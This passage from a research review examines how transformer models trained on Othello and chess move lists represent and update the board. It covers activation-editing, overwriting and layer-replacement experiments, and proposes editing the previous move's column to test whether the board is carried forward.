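|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | none | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers | piece deleted | 81.8 | 90.4 |
| 16 layers | none | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers | piece deleted | 85.4 | 92.0 |

Without the edit, most of the model's moves were illegal on the altered board because they moved the missing piece. With it, some were illegal on the original board because they moved another piece to the square that was now supposed to be empty. Deleting a pawn on c2 also made the model's record of the other pawns less distinct, which may explain some of the remaining 8–10% of illegal moves.

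Whether an edit works depends heavily on its strength. In *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis and Sukthankar (2025) deleted pieces from the internal board representation of a 12-layer chess model, testing 41 strengths. With a suitable strength, the model put about 92% of its probability on moves that were legal on the altered board. The best strength was high at the start of the game and soon settled at about 0.3 of the length of the column's normalized activation vector. Edits much stronger or weaker than the best strength failed.

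The effect of an edit also depends on its direction. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, compared several kinds of edit on a 12-layer chess model in nearly 500,000 trials. After an edit with the probe's direction, the model put 88.8% of its probability on moves legal on the altered board, compared with 41% with no edit. A random vector of the same length left the model's first choice unchanged 98.75% of the time. Directions from sparse autoencoders, which learn features without labels, did barely better than no edit. An edit can therefore fail because the researchers chose a poor direction, even when the model uses its representation of the board.

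### What an edit at the latest move can't reach

Suppose an experimenter edits column 20 so that it represents D5 as white, and the model then predicts exactly the moves that fit a white D5. The layers above the edit must have used column 20's record of D5. But this doesn't show how column 20 originally got the colour, because the edit would have had the same effect whether the column copied it from column 19, averaged it over ten earlier columns or worked it out from the moves.

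The experiment also stops too soon to show whether the model passes its board from one column to the next. The experimenter reads the prediction for move 21 from column 20, so there is no column 21 that could have picked up the white disc. The edit that subtracts the flipped direction has the same limitation.

In one part of their study, Davis and colleagues took the activations from six tokens later in the game and added them to the current column. The model then put only 55.0% of its probability on moves that were legal on the original board, and 62.0% on moves that were legal on the later one. This is weak evidence about whether the model carries the board forward, because they added the later vector at half strength without removing what was there, so the column held a mixture of two boards. Six tokens are also three single moves in their notation, so the two boards usually had different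 players to move. They also read the output from the column they had edited.

Davis and colleagues also compared the activations after different move orders that lead to the same chess board. At every layer, these were more alike than the activations for randomly paired games, by about half a standard deviation before the first layer and 7.6 standard deviations after the last. They conclude that the model's representation depends on the board and not on how the game reached it. Both accounts of updating predict this, since under either one the columns have to end up with the same board. Boards that many games reach tend to come early, after much the same moves in a different order, which could explain part of the similarity in the lower layers.

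### Edits that later layers undo

Later layers often undo an edit made to the model's internal board at a single layer. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the colour of a disc on C4 at the fifth layer, and the next layer changed it back. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the model stopped correcting it. Nanda and colleagues also found that the model's predictions changed only when they edited enough layers.

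An edit to the model's representation of the board at one layer may be undone because later layers collect colours from earlier columns again. If an experimenter turns D5 white in column 20 after layer 4, the earlier columns still represent it as black. The heads in layer 5 read those columns and write "black" into column 20. Li and colleagues gave this explanation when they described their method. The colour-copying mechanism found later, in which heads average over about ten moves, would have this effect.

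Nanda and colleagues suggested two other explanations. The first is that the edit changes one direction in column 20, but the column still contains information from its earlier layers, including the latest move and the discs it flipped. Later layers could use this information to work out the original colour again. The second is the "Hydra effect", in which later components of a language model compensate for the damage done by an intervention.

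Replacing the whole column can test the first of these. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a new 8-layer model on 5 million random games and inverted its linear probes to turn any chosen board into an activation vector. He then computed the vector for a board from a different game and overwrote the residual stream with it after one layer. This should leave nothing about the real game in the column.

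When Baldwin overwrote the column too early, the board mostly went back to that of the real game. The information must have come from outside the overwritten column, and it could only have entered through attention to earlier columns. Information left over in the overwritten column can't explain this case, though it may still contribute when an edit changes only one square. Self-repair is compatible with the attention explanation, because it describes what happens but not where the information comes from, and a model could repair itself by reading the earlier columns again.

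In about 28,000 trials, the overwriting worked best after layers 4 and 5, where the model's predicted moves largely matched the new board. Probes read the board most accurately at layer 6, but by then the replacement vector lacked other information the model needs to choose legal moves.

Edits at a single layer can also succeed. Baldwin changed the colours of two discs at layer 4, and the model's predictions matched the altered board almost perfectly. A strong enough edit can outweigh everything that later layers add for the original colour, so this result doesn't contradict the undoing. However, Baldwin tuned the edit's strength, and the two-disc success is a single example. In another example, changing A1 also changed B2, because the two squares' directions overlap.

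*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* tested single-layer edits. For a given board, the researchers chose two possible next moves, A and B. They ran the model on B, replaced the activations at one layer with a vector for the board after A, and compared the output with what the model predicts when A is played instead. On average over 50 games, the edit worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game, and had no effect in the last two layers. It also had no effect in one-layer models, although probes could read much of the board there. A model with four layers and one head behaved much like the full-sized one.

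The two games in that experiment differ only in the latest move, so the earlier columns are consistent with both boards. Attention to those columns should therefore weaken the edit less than in Baldwin's overwriting, where they all belong to a different game. Nobody has compared the two kinds of replacement in the same model. If edits that agree with the earlier columns lasted better than conflicting edits at the same layer, that would be good evidence that the earlier columns undo the conflicting ones.

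Baldwin also changed whose turn it was by training a probe to read which colour moves next, then adding the direction for the other colour. This had little immediate effect on the board, but over the next few layers the model relabelled most of the discs to suit the new player. It did this fairly well even when the edit came after layer 3, by which point most of the board is normally correct. The reversal was imperfect, and some wrong moves got high probability. The middle layers can evidently still change the board that the lower layers have produced. They may have collected the colours from earlier columns again, using the new turn to decide which labels to reverse, or swapped labels already in the column.

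These results are evidence against one simple version of carrying forward, in which a column receives the previous board once, applies the move and keeps the result. Such a column would not return to the true board after an edit. But a model that read only the previous column, but at every layer, would still undo edits, and so would one that read records from the whole game. To tell these two models apart, we need to know which earlier columns the correction comes from.

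### The last layer without most of its column

An experiment in the 2025 bachelor's thesis that described the color-copying mechanism seems to show that the last layer rebuilds the board from other columns. The student replaced the input to the last layer's MLP with the sum of the residual stream after the first layer and the output of the last layer's attention heads. Anything the six layers in between had written could then reach the MLP only through attention.

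| Measure, on 1,024 games | Normal model | Altered input |
|---|---|---|
| Top prediction illegal | 0.007% | 0.061% |
| F1 score for legal moves | 0.993 | 0.961 |

The model still worked well, though its F1 score fell from 0.993 to 0.961. The last layer may still have relied on its own column rather than fetching the board from earlier ones, because an attention head at position 20 can read position 20 as well as earlier positions. The heads could have copied the finished board, or even the finished list of legal moves, from the column's own residual stream and passed it to the MLP. They also chose where to attend using the full column, which the student had left intact at that point.

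The mix of heads in the last layer makes this quite likely. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, almost none of the heads in that layer are mine-heads, which never attend to the current position. About half are yours-heads or heads that attend to the newest moves, and both kinds can attend to the current position.

Two further runs would settle whether the last layer gets the board from earlier token positions. One would stop that layer's heads from attending to their own token position, and the other would let them attend only to it. If the model worked only in the first run, the last layer would be getting the board from earlier ones.

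The student also tried replacing the outputs of some middle layers with their averages at early positions in the game, and did the same for some lower layers at late positions. Both replacements hurt the model's performance. If the first one harmed predictions at later moves, then the model's computation at later positions depends on what the middle layers compute at earlier ones, not just on the list of moves. The write-up doesn't break down the errors by move, so the first replacement may have harmed only the early predictions.

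### Editing one move earlier

The most direct test is to edit how the column for move t−1 represents a square, without editing column t, and then read the board and the predicted moves from column t. The input moves stay the same, so the result depends on the information that passes from column t−1 to column t.

The best disc to edit is one that last changed several moves before move t, at move j, so that column t − 1 doesn't also hold the record of the change. A second edit can then test whether column t reads that record directly. The experimenter changes the disc in column j but holds the columns between j and t at their original values, so they can't pass the change on.

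| How column t gets the disc's colour | Edit column t−1 only | Edit column j only, holding the columns between |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the board forward from t−1 | wrong colour | right colour |
| Rebuilds it from the bare moves | right colour | right colour |
| Looks up the record of the last change | right colour | wrong colour |
| Averages over about ten columns | right colour, but less clearly | depends on how far back j is |

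The color-copying mechanism predicts the fourth row. With the invented weights used earlier, column t−1 has a weight of 0.30, so after the edit the right color still outweighs the wrong one, 0.70 to 0.30. If the experimenter also edits column t−2, the wrong color outweighs the right one, 0.55 to 0.45. Editing one more column at a time would show how many columns the model relies on. Averaging should fail gradually, whereas strict carrying would fail at the first edit.

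The test has to check more than the edited disc's own colour, because an earlier board may also determine which discs the latest move flips. In the four-move example game, E4 is white after move 3. Suppose the experimenter turns it black in column 3 only, and White then plays C4 as before. C4 flips D4 on the real board because E4 is white, but not on the altered board, where C4 is still legal because it outflanks C5.

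| What column 4 takes from column 3 | E4 in column 4 | D4 in column 4 | Legal moves for Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither E4's colour nor the basis for the flip | white | white | B3 to B7, C3, D3, E3, F3 |
| E4's colour only | black | white | B3 to B7, C3, D3 |
| The basis for the flip only | white | black | B3 to B7, E3, F3, F4 |
| Both | black | black | B3 to B7 |

The first row is full rebuilding and the last is carrying forward. The third row is the mixed method, which works out the flips from the previous board and takes the other colours from records. The predicted moves differ in all four cases, so the experimenter could tell them apart without relying on a probe. A real test should use boards from the middle of many games, because Nanda and colleagues suspect that the model has memorized the openings. E4 is also a starting disc, so the model can get its original colour without reading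 any column.

The edit would need to start at a low layer, because column t reads both the lower and upper layers of column t−1. Varying the starting layer would show at what depth the model passes the colour on. Editing the output of the last layer of column t−1 would be a good check on the method. No other column can read that output, so the edit should not affect column t, whichever account is right.

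If the edit had no effect, the result would be harder to interpret. Column t might not use the previous board, information from the other columns might have outweighed it, or the edit might have been too weak or used a poor direction. The experimenter could rule out the last possibility by making the same edit in column t−1 and checking that the prediction for move t changes as it should. If it does, and the board in column t stays the same, then the edit changed a board that the model uses, but column t didn't depend on that board alone.

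No published study of a model that learned Othello or chess from move lists seems to have made this edit. Li and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Davis and colleagues all edited the latest position. Davis and colleagues graded each edit at the token where they made it. Baldwin's overwriting and the single-layer edits in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* also test what the model predicts from the edited board.

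The closest experiments are on simpler tasks. Grant and colleagues replaced activations in models that count, and Li, Guo and Andreas did so in models that track rearrangements. Li, Guo and Andreas also predicted that if a model applied the rearrangements one at a time, replacing only the activations above layer t at the position of step t would not change the final answer.

The experiment needs more care in Othello, because each column holds its own move, the flips and a board. Replacing the whole column for move t−1 would remove the record of the move along with the board. Column t would then lose a disc under either account, so only editing a single square's colour would distinguish between the two.
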